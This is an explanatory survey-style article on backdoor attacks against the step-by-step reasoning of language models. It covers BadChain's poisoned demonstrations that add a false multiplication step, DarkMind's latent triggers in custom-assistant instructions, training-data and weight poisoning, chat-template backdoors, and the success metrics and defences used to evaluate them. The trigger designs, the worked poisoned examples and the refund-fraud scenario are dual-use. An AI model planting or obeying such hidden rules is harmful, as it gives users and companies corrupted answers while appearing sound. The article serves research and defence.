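# Backdoors in the reasoning steps of chain-of-thought language models

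## Chain of thought, backdoors, and attacks on the steps between question and answer

A reasoning backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The model solves problems normally until a cue chosen by the attacker appears. It may then insert a false step or stop showing its reasoning, and the result often still looks plausible. Reasoning backdoors apply an older kind of attack to chain-of-thought reasoning, a common way to get better answers from language models. *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), traces backdoors back to work in computer vision.

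### Writing the steps down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. When a user asks for only an answer, the model has to work it out within the few tokens of the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting makes the model write intermediate steps first. The user can put a few demonstrations, which are questions with worked solutions, in the prompt for the model to imitate, or simply tell the model to think step by step. Neither method changes the model itself. The steps help because each one becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, but this also means that later steps build on a false step as readily as on a correct one.

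Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write a long chain of thought before answering, without special prompting, because their developers trained them to. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store this behavior. The text of one chain of thought is called a trace. A trace is sometimes a good record of how the model reached its answer, but nothing guarantees that the answer came from it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a trace reflects the model's real computation.

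### From a label to a step

An ordinary backdoor maps a trigger directly to an output, with no intermediate steps to corrupt. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) gives the standard example of a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The attacker adds some training examples that contain a trigger, in this case a meaningless string of characters, and carry the wrong label. The trained model still classifies normal text correctly, but it gives the attacker's label when the string appears. Triggers can be much less conspicuous. Attackers have used sentence structures and writing styles, and one attack in the survey activates only when several pieces of a trigger are all present in different parts of the prompt.

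Suppose a model that shows its working is asked what six tickets at £15 each cost after a £10 voucher. If it reasons correctly, it multiplies to get £90, subtracts to get £80, and stops. When its trigger is present, a backdoored model writes the same two steps, then adds a third, called a backdoor reasoning step. Here, that step adds a 5% booking fee that the question never mentioned, so the model answers £84.

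This attack differs from the older one in two ways. The attacker plants a rule instead of a fixed output, so the wrong answer varies with the question and no suspicious constant appears across many outputs. The wrong answer also follows from the text above it, so a reader who checks only whether the conclusion fits the working will find that it does. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the false step is written out, and a reader who asks whether tickets of this kind carry a booking fee can notice it.

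### Where an attacker gets in

The easiest way to insert a backdoor is through the prompt. In BadChain (2024), the attacker corrupts the demonstrations in the prompt. Attackers can also use customised assistants, which one person configures with standing instructions and many others use. Xu and Parhi describe attacks in which those instructions tell the model to return a chosen label whenever a certain word, sentence structure or topic occurs. Attackers must control some part of the prompt that the victim does not write and probably does not read. They do not need access to the model's weights or training, so they can target closed commercial models. The trigger must also appear, so the attacker has to insert it into the user's question or choose a cue that will occur by itself. DarkMind, a 2025 attack, avoids this problem by using a latent trigger, which appears in the model's own reasoning.

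Hu and colleagues point out that prompt attacks leave the planted text in the prompt, where an inspection can find it. They also report that poisoned demonstrations compete with what the model learned in training, which makes their effect less stable than one built in by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset).

The second point of entry is training data. In an attack called poisoning, the attacker gets corrupted examples into a dataset that somebody will train on. It is not entirely clear from the literature how much control this takes. Xu and Parhi say it requires full access to the dataset and influence over the training process, while Hu and colleagues describe attacks that needed very few malicious instructions. The percentage of poisoned examples can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. Poisoning 5% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples takes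 500 corrupted examples, which is hard for an outsider to insert but easy for the person who assembles the set.

That person may well be the attacker, who then introduces the backdoor through the weights of a shared model. *MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker fine-tunes a model, publishes the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as a high-quality release, and waits for people to download it. The victims cannot access the training data or logs. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to a public repository and claim that it is safe, as Hasan and Hossain (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*.

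An attacker can also tamper with model weights stored on someone else's systems. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a technique called Lazarus. The researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without any retraining, and the model then issued an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Lazarus plants a command, not a reasoning step, but any direct edit of the weights would require the same access. An attacker could get that access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system.

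Attackers can also plant a backdoor in the chat template, a small program that ships with open-weight models and wraps every user message before the model processes it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* shows that someone who distributes a model with a modified template can do this without touching the training pipeline or the victim's servers. The weights can be clean, so comparing weights would not reveal the backdoor.

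### Counting success

Papers on these attacks report a few numbers, and the same name sometimes refers to different counts. Suppose a tester has 200 ticket questions of the kind above.

- Without the trigger, the backdoored model answers 160 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 80%. If the untouched model got 164, the backdoor has cost two percentage points.
- With the trigger, the booking fee appears in 180 of the 200 traces. Counted by the appearance of the planted step, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%.
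- In 150 of those 180, the final figure is exactly the correct price plus 5%. The target-answer rate, which BadChain reports separately as ASRt, is 75%.

In the remaining 30 traces, the model added the fee but also made an unrelated mistake. To reach the attacker's exact answer, the model must do the rest of the problem correctly, so a weak model will have a low target-answer rate even if it includes the false step every time. Comparisons between weak and strong models therefore depend heavily on whether a paper counts false steps or target answers.

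Zeng and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a constrained optimisation. With x for a question, τ for the trigger and M′ for the backdoored version of a clean model M, the attacker chooses poisoned data to maximise

E[ 1( answer of M′ to x with τ = target answer ) ]

subject to CA(M) − CA(M′) ≤ ε, where CA is clean accuracy and ε is the loss the attacker will tolerate. The indicator 1(·) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, so the quantity to maximise is simply a target-answer rate. They publish it as "ASR". Their percentages and a percentage that counts planted steps belong in different columns.

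Some attacks do not show up in either clean accuracy or the ordinary success rate. BadReasoner, a 2025 attack, makes a model reason at enormous length and still reach the correct answer. Hu and colleagues observe that clean accuracy would stay high and the success rate would be near zero even while the attack worked as intended and wasted computing time. Breaking of Thought (BoT), which makes a model skip its reasoning, needed separate measures of how often the model skips the trace when the trigger is present and how often it reasons properly when the trigger is absent.

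### What a trigger can leave behind

The outcomes differ in what a reader can find in the output. BadChain, BoT and BadReasoner illustrate three of them. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) presents a gradual attack that can produce bad reasoning with a right answer. As the model is exposed to more harmless-looking triggers, its reasoning goes from correct to weak, then to incorrect with a right answer, and finally to incorrect with a wrong answer. MirageBackdoor, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, does the opposite, producing good reasoning with a wrong answer.

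| Trace | Final answer | Example | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Wrong | BadChain | A false or unneeded step |
| Corrupted | Right | Cancerous Backdoor, at its intermediate stage | A false step, though no wrong answer prompts anyone to look for it |
| Sound | Wrong | MirageBackdoor | An answer that the steps do not support |
| Missing | Less reliable | Breaking of Thought | No working at all |
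| Overlong | Right | BadReasoner | Length, delay and cost |

The table describes what a triggered model writes, which can differ from what the attacker put into the training set. Thought-Transfer, another attack that *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* summarises, changes the reasoning in its training examples but keeps their questions and correct answers. The learned behaviour still carries over to tasks the examples never covered.

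A sound trace followed by a wrong answer is the outcome that conflicts most with the idea of a chain of thought, and it is hard to produce. When an attacker trains a model on sound traces with wrong answers, most of the training signal comes from the traces because they are far longer than the answers. The few answer tokens are not enough to overcome the model's strong tendency to give the answer its reasoning supports. Zeng and colleagues got around this by adding training text after the visible output. The user never sees this text because generation stops before it.

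With 5% of the training data poisoned, their models gave the attacker's answer on 84% to 96% of triggered questions, averaged over four datasets, and average clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. The same two-stage training without the extra text averaged 45% to 72%, with near-perfect results on one dataset and zero on another. The smaller of the two Llama models reached only 64% on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, so the summary claim of "over 90%" does not hold everywhere. All five models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, so these results do not establish how a large model with long reasoning training would behave.

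### Associative, passive and active attacks

Hu and colleagues instead classify attacks by what the model does with its reasoning. In an associative attack, the link between trigger and output is so strong that the model bypasses its reasoning. The old sentiment backdoor and BoT belong here. In a passive attack, the attacker embeds a rule or instruction and the model follows it through its reasoning. They put BadReasoner in this group, along with ShadowCoT, which alters internal attention pathways so that the model's reasoning traces are coherent but wrong. In an active attack, such as BadChain, the attacker supplies corrupted examples. The attack is active in the sense that the model itself generalises the flawed pattern to new questions.

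The scheme reflects a practical difference, since associative and passive attacks usually require fine-tuning or a lot of poisoned data, while active attacks mostly work through text supplied when the model is running. But it is less reliable for classifying actual attacks.

Hu and colleagues class DarkMind as passive, but they describe it as embedding its triggers "using in-context examples", and they define an active attack as one that uses malicious in-context examples. They also class instruction backdoors in customised assistants as passive because the model obeys a rule, although the visible effect, a trigger that yields a fixed label, is typical of an associative attack. The problem seems to be that the definitions mix how an attacker plants the behaviour with what the behaviour does to the reasoning, and these vary independently.

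The active class also includes attacks that are not backdoors in the usual sense or by the survey's own definition, because nothing in them lies dormant until a cue arrives. One injects small errors early in a chain of thought and lets them spread. Another gets the model to commit to an answer before it reasons, and a third uses step-by-step questioning to recover knowledge that developers had tried to erase. MirageBackdoor, published about six months after the survey, fits none of the classes well. The associative class is the closest, since a trigger leads directly to a target answer and the steps stay uncorrupted, but here the model writes out its reasoning in full and then disregards it instead of skipping it.

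### Cases outside research

There is little evidence that anyone has used such a backdoor against real victims. Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus, according to Help Net Security, but Lazarus is only one technique, and Microsoft's own researchers devised it. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, claims that backdoored models have already happened "in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model uploaded to a public hub to demonstrate that a copy altered to insert lies could pass for the original. PoisonGPT planted false statements rather than false reasoning steps.

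Real attackers have used model hubs to distribute conventional malware. The security firm Synacktiv recounts that researchers found malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, whose files hid code that opened a remote connection as soon as someone loaded them. The malicious behavior came from this code rather than from anything the model had learned, so a scan of the file can in principle find it. The case shows that attackers will distribute tampered models and that they can reach other people's systems this way. None of these accounts documents criminal or hostile use of a reasoning backdoor.

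People disagree about how much comfort to take from this. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the framing "gets ahead of the evidence", though he agreed that the research warrants preparation. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that researchers usually tie one very specific phrase to one very specific behaviour, and that a model attacked so naively would be unlikely to reach production.

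However, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence, because backdoors are designed to stay hidden. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detection inherently challenging because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original, unmodified weights, so an organisation that has never done this would struggle to identify a case to report. Attackers also may not need much skill, since ITPro quotes Microsoft as saying that an AI coding agent "discovered most of this threat autonomously".

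## Poisoned demonstrations that teach a false step

Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present BadChain as the first backdoor attack on chain-of-thought prompting. The attack needs access only to the prompt, so they could run it on commercial models such as GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues had already used poisoned demonstrations in DecodingTrust, a 2023 assessment of GPT models. They put a trigger into some of the example questions and changed the answers to the attacker's target. This generally works when the task is to label a text as positive or negative, but it mostly fails on problems that take several steps. Xiang and colleagues think this is because a few examples can override the loose associations behind a label, whereas the answer to a word problem follows from a coherent series of steps. If the steps lead to 6 and the demonstration then gives 12.6, the model is unlikely to learn the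 wrong number, so BadChain adds a step that gets from 6 to 12.6.

### One extra line of working

A clean demonstration consists of a question q, reasoning steps x₁ to x_M, and the correct answer a:

d = [ q, x₁, …, x_M, a ]

The attacker turns it into

d̃ = [ q + t, x₁, …, x_M, x\*, ã ]

where t is the trigger, x\* is the backdoor reasoning step and ã is the answer the attacker wants. The original steps stay as they were. The attacker does this to some of the demonstrations, usually leaves the others clean, and adds t to the question that the model is supposed to get wrong.

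In one standard arithmetic demonstration, a grove has 15 trees, workers plant more until it has 21, and the question is how many they planted. The correct working is 21 − 15 = 6. In the poisoned version, the question ends with an odd, unrelated phrase. The working still subtracts 15 from 21, but then it repeats the phrase, multiplies 6 by 2.1, and gives 12.6 as the answer. Three more demonstrations in the same prompt follow this pattern with different numbers, and four others have neither the phrase nor the multiplication. When a new question ends with the phrase, the model solves it and then multiplies the result by 2.1.

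The factor of 2.1 is arbitrary. For multiple-choice questions, Xiang and colleagues used a step that shifts the answer forward by one letter. For yes/no questions, the step reverses the answer, and for a task that involves joining letters, it reverses the order of the letters.

An attentive reader could easily notice any of these steps. One demonstration gives the number of trees planted as 12.6, which is not a whole number. Another moves the answer from E to F, although the question offers only A to E. The yes/no step says to take the opposite answer because the trigger phrase is present. The models copied these steps anyway, so a step evidently does not have to make sense to be learned. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose other operations, which would be hard to audit, but their main experiments use these conspicuous ones.

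They tried two types of trigger. One was a short string of symbols, which a spelling checker might remove before it reached the model. The other was a phrase of a few rare words, which they got by asking a language model for a phrase that would not change the answer to the question. The exact string does not seem to matter much. With three other meaningless strings, the attack success rate on GPT-4 ranged from 69% to 100% across the benchmarks.

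### What the false step contributes

As baselines, Xiang and colleagues ran two versions of the older DecodingTrust attack on the same tasks. Both add the trigger and change the answer but insert no false step. One keeps the correct working in the demonstrations, and the other shows only questions and answers. Neither exceeded an ASR of 18.3%, and poisoning more of the demonstrations did not help. BadChain's average ASR ranged from 76.6% to 97.0% across models.

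Comparing the attack with the baselines on ASR may be unfair, since ASR is meant to capture the false step and the baselines have no false step to copy. The target-answer rate (ASRt) avoids that problem, and the baselines stayed at or below 15.8% on five of the six benchmarks. The exception is StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, where one baseline reached an ASRt of 42.4% on Google's PaLM2 with an ASR of zero. The attacker's target on a yes/no question is the wrong answer, so every ordinary mistake counts as a success. PaLM2 already got 39.4% of the questions wrong with the same demonstrations and no trigger, so the trigger added only 3 percentage points. Any target-answer rate on StrategyQA therefore needs to be compared with the model's normal error rate.

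Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger phrase while solving grade-school word problems from GSM8K. With BadChain's demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4's output usually described the phrase as a signal to multiply the result of the standard calculation by 2.1, and added that this "wouldn't be applied" in normal circumstances. With the baseline's demonstrations, its output stated that the phrase "does not seem to have any significant role in the questions". It also mentioned that some of the example answers had changed, but not consistently.

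This fits the idea that the false step links the trigger to the wrong answer, but it is weaker evidence than the baselines because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may not be faithful. GPT-4 sometimes explained the rule correctly but left the false step out of its solution. In one case it worked out the attacker's answer, 126%, and rejected it because a percentage that high made no sense in the problem. In another it explained the phrase but never answered the question. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the request for an explanation changed the end of the question, where the trigger was supposed to appear.

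They add that a defender could not use this method for detection, because the defender does not know the trigger. That is true if the defender sees only the model's outputs, but anyone who can read the whole prompt can see the trigger several times, next to a multiplication that the problem does not call for.

### Adding the step and reaching the target

The main experiments covered four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama2. The GPT versions date from June 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Three of the six benchmarks are arithmetic: GSM8K, a similar set named ASDiv, and algebra problems from the easier levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The others are CSQA, which has multiple-choice questions about common sense; StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions; and Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several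 words. Xiang and colleagues tested each combination of model and benchmark with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and with self-consistency, in which the model answers ten times and the majority answer is used. ASR was higher with stronger models and usually with self-consistency. In a smaller test on Llama2, the attack also worked with a prompting method that breaks each question into sub-questions. The false step went into the last sub-question, and ASR was 62.2%.

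Attacks with a high ASR sometimes failed to produce the attacker's intended answer. One of the largest gaps was for Llama2 on MATH with the symbol trigger, where ASR was 82.4% and ASRt was 5.0%. Llama2 answered only 119 of these problems; 98 solutions contained the false step, and six gave the attacker's exact answer. Llama2 could rarely find the correct result it was supposed to multiply. With the same poisoned demonstrations and no trigger, it solved 23 of the 119.

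That seems to be only part of the explanation. If the false step appeared equally often on problems that Llama2 could and could not solve, about 19 solutions should have reached the target, but only six did. The same rough calculation predicts an ASRt of 88% for GPT-4 on GSM8K, close to the measured 89.0%. On harder problems with a weaker model, the trigger may disrupt the earlier steps, or the model may get the extra multiplication wrong.

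The attack is also meant to preserve accuracy on clean questions, which don't contain the trigger. Xiang and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy negligible in most cases, and for GPT-4 it was. But GPT-3.5 fell from 59.6% to 42.6% on MATH with the symbol trigger, and Llama2 fell from 49.6% to 30.5% on GSM8K with the phrase trigger. Someone who compared the poisoned prompt with an ordinary one on a few dozen questions would probably notice losses of that size, even if they didn't suspect an attack.

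### Where the trigger goes and how many examples carry it

In the main experiments, the trigger comes at the end of the question, both in the demonstrations and in the question the model must answer (in CSQA, just before the answer choices). Xiang and colleagues then moved the trigger within the new question, leaving the demonstrations unchanged, and tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from each benchmark. On GSM8K, ASR fell from 97.0% to 6% with the trigger in the middle of the question and to 10% with it at the start. ASR also fell sharply on ASDiv, to 17% and 27% respectively, but less on MATH, to 46% and 75%.

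ASR on StrategyQA was 100% in both positions, and ASR on CSQA and Letter stayed above 90%. The StrategyQA demonstrations include a statement that the phrase is "in the question", which might teach the model to look for it anywhere. But the CSQA and Letter demonstrations contain no such statement, so this can't fully explain the results. On CSQA with the trigger in the middle, the false step appeared 99% of the time, but only 22% of the answers were the attacker's target.

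On arithmetic, most of the drop in ASR seems to come from putting the trigger in different positions in the demonstrations and the question. When the trigger was in the middle of both, ASR on GSM8K recovered to 65.9%. GPT-4 had apparently learned to respond to a phrase in a particular position more than to the phrase itself. An attacker who can write the whole prompt can easily keep the position the same, but one who has to insert the phrase into somebody else's question may not be able to.

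The attacker must also decide how many demonstrations to poison. Poisoning more of them generally raised the ASR, but GPT-4's clean accuracy dropped to near zero as the poisoned share approached 100%. Without clean demonstrations, the model has no example of a normal solution to follow when the trigger is absent. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, Xiang and colleagues poisoned four of the eight demonstrations. With all eight poisoned, GPT-3.5 kept a clean accuracy of 69.0% on GSM8K, only about three points below normal, and it is not clear why the two models differed.

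On CSQA, GPT-4's ASR departed from the general pattern, falling when four or five demonstrations carried the trigger and then rising again. Xiang and colleagues traced this to a single demonstration, and the dip disappeared when they used a different set of demonstrations. They guess that this demonstration resembled something in GPT-4's training data. An attacker would not need to understand the cause, because a trial on 20 questions was enough to find the best settings.

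### A rerun on Llama models

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoors in language models. They used the symbol trigger and the published code, and ran complete datasets, whereas Xiang and colleagues had tested Llama2 on a sample. Both teams tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama2 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

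| Benchmark | Poisoned demonstrations | ASR, Xiang and colleagues | ASR, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6 of 8, then 8 of 8 in the rerun | 65.7% | 94.7% |
| MATH | 6 of 8 | 82.4% | 45.4% |
| ASDiv | 5 of 8 | 83.7% | 33.1% |
| CSQA | 4 of 7 | 66.4% | 12.9% |
| StrategyQA | 5 of 6 | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| Letter | 2 of 4 | 40.0% | 8.8% |

On the five benchmarks where both teams poisoned the same number of demonstrations, ASR was 31 to 54 percentage points lower in the rerun than in the original. Li and colleagues describe their ASR as only slightly lower and suggest that compressing the model to 4-bit precision lowered performance somewhat. Chance variation in the original samples of 100 to 229 questions could not explain gaps that large on every benchmark. The rerun got a higher ASR on GSM8K, but with every demonstration poisoned. BadChain can work on an open model, but how well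 it works seems to depend on details of the set-up that neither team isolated.

The clean accuracy reported in the rerun after the attack was probably measured on questions containing the trigger. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K, Li and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell from 88.5% before the attack to 0.9% after it. On StrategyQA, their clean accuracy and target-answer rate add up to almost exactly 100% for all five models. That would be a strange coincidence if the two numbers came from different questions, but it is expected if both came from the same triggered yes/no questions, where every wrong answer is the target answer. If so, the 0.9% reflects only wrong answers to triggered questions and isn't evidence that the attack ruins clean accuracy.

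A second benchmark, *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), used BadChain to attack two smaller Llama2 models on text classification, which needs little reasoning. On sentiment, ASR was 69.75% and 62.25%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. On sorting encyclopedia entries by type, it was 18.88% and 11.00%. Several attacks that fine-tuned the model reached 95% to 100% on the same tasks. BadChain perhaps does badly on these tasks because it relies on fitting a false step into a series of steps, and they involve no such series.

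### Defences that change the demonstrations

Many existing backdoor defences clean up training data or repair a model's weights. BadChain changes neither, so Xiang and colleagues tried two defences that alter the demonstrations. Shuffle randomly reorders the reasoning steps in each demonstration, so that the false step no longer reliably leads from the correct result to the wrong answer. Shuffle++ randomly reorders all the words in the steps. The researchers tested both defences on GPT-4 with the symbol trigger.

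| Benchmark | ASR: no defence | ASR: Shuffle | ASR: Shuffle++ | Clean accuracy: no defence | Clean accuracy: Shuffle | Clean accuracy: Shuffle++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 37.7% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 53.5% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 60.6% | 48.6% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 63.4% | 5.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
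| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 48.7% | 0.7% | 82.8% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| Letter | 92.6% | 75.6% | 20.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

The clean accuracy figures come from unpoisoned prompts, so they show how much each defence would reduce accuracy for ordinary users. On GSM8K, Shuffle lowers clean accuracy by 7.6 points, and the attack still succeeds more than a third of the time. Shuffle++ stops the attack almost completely, but GPT-4 then gets nearly half of the problems wrong, so neither defence would be acceptable to someone who needs correct arithmetic.

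Xiang and colleagues conclude that the defences are ineffective overall, which seems too harsh for the two commonsense benchmarks. Shuffle++ cuts ASR on StrategyQA from 99.1% to 0.7% and lowers accuracy by 3.8 points, and it does almost as well on CSQA. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that Shuffle++ preserves high accuracy in very few cases. GPT-4 seems to need the demonstrations much less for these questions than for arithmetic, so scrambling them does little harm.

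Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, add clean demonstrations to the prompt and leave the suspect ones in place. They assume that a model reading a poisoned prompt learns two things at once, the real task and the attack, and that the two compete. Let R be the probability the model gives to the task, divided by the probability it gives to the attack, after reading the demonstrations. They derive an upper limit on the chance that a triggered question gets the attacker's answer rather than the correct one:

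chance of attack ≤ 1 / (R + 1)

If the two are equally likely, R is 1 and the limit is 50%. If R rises to 9, the limit falls to 10%. With m poisoned and n clean demonstrations, R is proportional to

(prior ratio) × (poisoned factor)^m × (clean factor)^n

The prior ratio is how strongly the model favoured the task over the attack before it read anything, and each factor is how much better the task explains one demonstration of that kind than the attack does. A clean demonstration fits the task at least as well as the attack, so its factor is at least 1, and adding more clean demonstrations should lower the limit. ICLShield picks half of its additions for their similarity to the poisoned demonstrations, since the defender does not know the trigger, and the other half for the model's high confidence in their answers.

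Ren and colleagues report that ICLShield beat existing defences by 26.02% on average across 11 open models and three types of task. The theory behind it is less sound, partly because it deals only with questions and answers and doesn't represent a false step separately. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the task and the attack are independent, but the model allows only those two possibilities, so their probabilities should add up to one. In practice, a defender with a supply of trusted demonstrations could use those and discard the suspect ones, so ICLShield and shuffling are only useful to someone who has to keep an untrusted prompt.

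Other defences inspect the model's output instead of changing the demonstrations. Chain-of-Scrutiny, for example, has the model check its own reasoning against its answer. Hu and colleagues list two prompt defences, which ask the model to restate the question before it starts or to criticise its first attempt, but both are meant for attacks that make a model commit to an answer too early. Li and colleagues evaluated seven backdoor defences but tried none on BadChain, because they found no public implementations of defences for this kind of attack.

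### Who controls both the examples and the question

To use BadChain, an attacker has to put poisoned demonstrations in the prompt and a trigger in the question. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a user might buy a prompt from a dishonest prompt-engineering service, or that an attacker might compromise a chatbot or a formatting tool and intercept the user's text on its way to the model. Ren and colleagues also point to agent systems and shared prompt templates, where users may not control the demonstrations.

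The attacker's control differs across these situations. Someone who sells a prompt template controls the demonstrations but not what the buyer later asks. The template could add the trigger to every question, but then every answer would be wrong and the buyer would soon notice. An interceptor controls everything the user sends, but could just as easily change a number in the question, which needs no backdoor and leaves no strange multiplication in the working. The main advantage of a backdoor here is that a poisoned template can pass a buyer's tests and do harm only on chosen occasions.

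The attack makes more sense if the attacker is one of the people asking the questions. Suppose a company uses a model to calculate refunds and has copied its demonstrations from a poisoned public template. A customer who knows the trigger could add it to a claim and receive 2.1 times the correct amount, while every other claim came out right. The customer would not need to break into anything. This differs slightly from the situation that Xiang and colleagues describe, because the victim is the company rather than the person who typed the question.

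The false step must also go unnoticed. Xiang and colleagues argue that people will often not inspect the output because the problem is too hard for them, the output goes straight into another program, or there are too many answers to read. The first reason is the least convincing, since a reader who cannot solve an equation can still notice an out-of-place phrase followed by a multiplication by 2.1. Automated systems and large batches are more of a concern, although a program could search the output for a repeated odd phrase.

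Attackers probably have fewer opportunities for this attack now than in 2024. Reasoning models do not need demonstrations, so users have less reason to borrow worked examples from strangers. The attack remains possible whenever a prompt includes examples that somebody else wrote.

An attacker who cannot edit the question needs a trigger that people will type by themselves, and BadChain seems to work poorly with such triggers. *DarkMind* (2025) reports a test on GPT-4o with StrategyQA questions, using a very common English word as the trigger for the answer "false". BadChain produced that answer 52% of the time, about what one would expect from true-or-false questions without an attack. The DarkMind attack, which puts its rule in the standing instructions of a customised assistant, produced it 93% of the time. The comparison comes from DarkMind's own developers, but the result is plausible,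 since Xiang and colleagues chose rare phrases and meaningless strings for BadChain because a trigger works best when it has little to do with the text around it.

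## Triggers that arise inside the model's own reasoning

Zhen Guo and Reza Tourani released *DarkMind* in January 2025 and revised it that November. In this attack, the attacker publishes a customised assistant, such as a maths helper in OpenAI's GPT Store, and writes a rule into its standing instructions. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model follows the rule and changes the answer if a certain symbol, word or letter appears in its own reasoning. Unlike BadChain, the attack needs no demonstrations or additions to the question.

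### Changing a step or adding one at the end

Guo and Tourani write normal reasoning as a function f that turns a question q and steps r₁ to r_n into a result R:

R = f(r₁, …, r_n | q)

An instant trigger τ takes effect at the step where it appears. If that is step i, the model alters step i, and the change carries through every later step:

R′ = f(r₁, …, r_{i−1}, r′_i(τ), r′_{i+1}(τ), …, r′_n(τ) | q)

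With a retrospective trigger, the model first finishes the correct solution. It then checks its working for the trigger and, if it finds it, appends m further steps:

R′ = f(R, r′_{n+1}(τ), …, r′_{n+m}(τ) | q)

BadChain's extra multiplication has the same form as a retrospective attack with one added step, except that its trigger is in the question. Guo and Tourani tested five types of latent trigger.

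| Trigger type | What activates it | What the model does | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | An arithmetic operation | Replaces it with a different operation | Instant |
| Operand | An arithmetic operation | Changes one of its numbers by a fixed amount | Instant |
| Insertion | An arithmetic operation | Multiplies the finished answer by a fixed factor | Retrospective |
| Common word | An everyday word | Moves a multiple-choice answer on by one letter, or swaps true and false | Retrospective |
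| Character | A single letter | Reverses the letters of the answer | Retrospective |

### Strawberries and jars

One problem in *DarkMind* is about making jam. The correct solution adds 16, 36 and 18 strawberries to get 70. At seven strawberries per jar, that makes 10 jars, which sell for $4 each, or $40 in total.

Suppose the attacker uses an operand trigger that adds 1 to the number on the left of each plus sign. The following is a constructed example, not a recorded output:

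- (16 + 1) + 36 = 53
- (53 + 1) + 18 = 72
- 72 ÷ 7 ≈ 10.3 jars
- 10.3 jars at $4 each ≈ $41

An answer of $41 looks reasonable, and a reader who skims the working may not notice two stray 1s. But the fraction could reveal the attack, because jam isn't sold in tenths of a jar. If the model rounded down to 10 whole jars, it would reach the correct answer of $40 and the attack would fail. The other arithmetic triggers would affect this problem differently. An operator trigger that turned addition into subtraction would give 16 − 36 − 18 = −38 strawberries, which is absurd. An insertion trigger that doubled the result would leave the original working intact and add a step that turned $40 into $80.

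The recorded outputs follow the rule less closely. In a problem about recycling, the correct answer is $6 for cans plus $6 for newspapers, or $12. GPT-4o gave $13, as the operand rule required, but only after writing the correct sum and changing it "according to the rule". The trigger was supposed to act instantly, but the model effectively applied it retrospectively, leaving both the right answer and a mention of the rule in the trace. GPT-4o-mini also altered two multiplications, which the rule told it to leave alone, and gave $29. In a problem about Lego bricks that involved only division and subtraction, it still changed a number and gave 244 instead of 245.

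Guo and Tourani also recorded where the operand trigger took effect when GPT-4o solved 125 problems from GSM8K. Addition appeared at 102 steps, and GPT-4o altered 75 of them. It altered half of those in the first two steps (23 of 46) and 93% from the third step onwards (52 of 56). Guo and Tourani suggest that the attack is more effective at later steps because they combine earlier results. A simpler explanation, suggested by the recycling problem, is that GPT-4o tends to apply the rule once, to the final sum. In most problems where addition appeared at several steps, GPT-4o altered only one or two of those steps.

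### What the two rates count

*DarkMind* reports a trigger success rate (TSR) and an attack success rate (ASRt). TSR is an F1 score, a standard measure that combines two proportions. Precision is the share of activations that happened when the trigger really was present, and recall is the share of real triggers that led to an activation:

TSR = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model could therefore have a TSR of 80% even if it applied the rule to every triggered question, if it also applied the rule to many untriggered ones. The TSR alone doesn't show how often the rule took effect on triggered questions.

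The definition of ASRt depends on the trigger. For the insertion, common-word and character triggers, it is the share of triggered questions that end in exactly the attacker's answer, much like BadChain's target-answer rate. For the operator and operand triggers, it is the share that end in any wrong answer, so GPT-4o-mini's $29 counts as a success even though the correct result under the rule was $13. The operand rule specifies an exact result, so Guo and Tourani could have counted only that result as a success.

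Ordinary mistakes also raise the looser rate, ASRt. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, GPT-3.5 got 57.9% of questions wrong without a backdoor. Its ASRt with the operand trigger was 67.5%, so the attack may have added only about 10 points.

### Results by trigger

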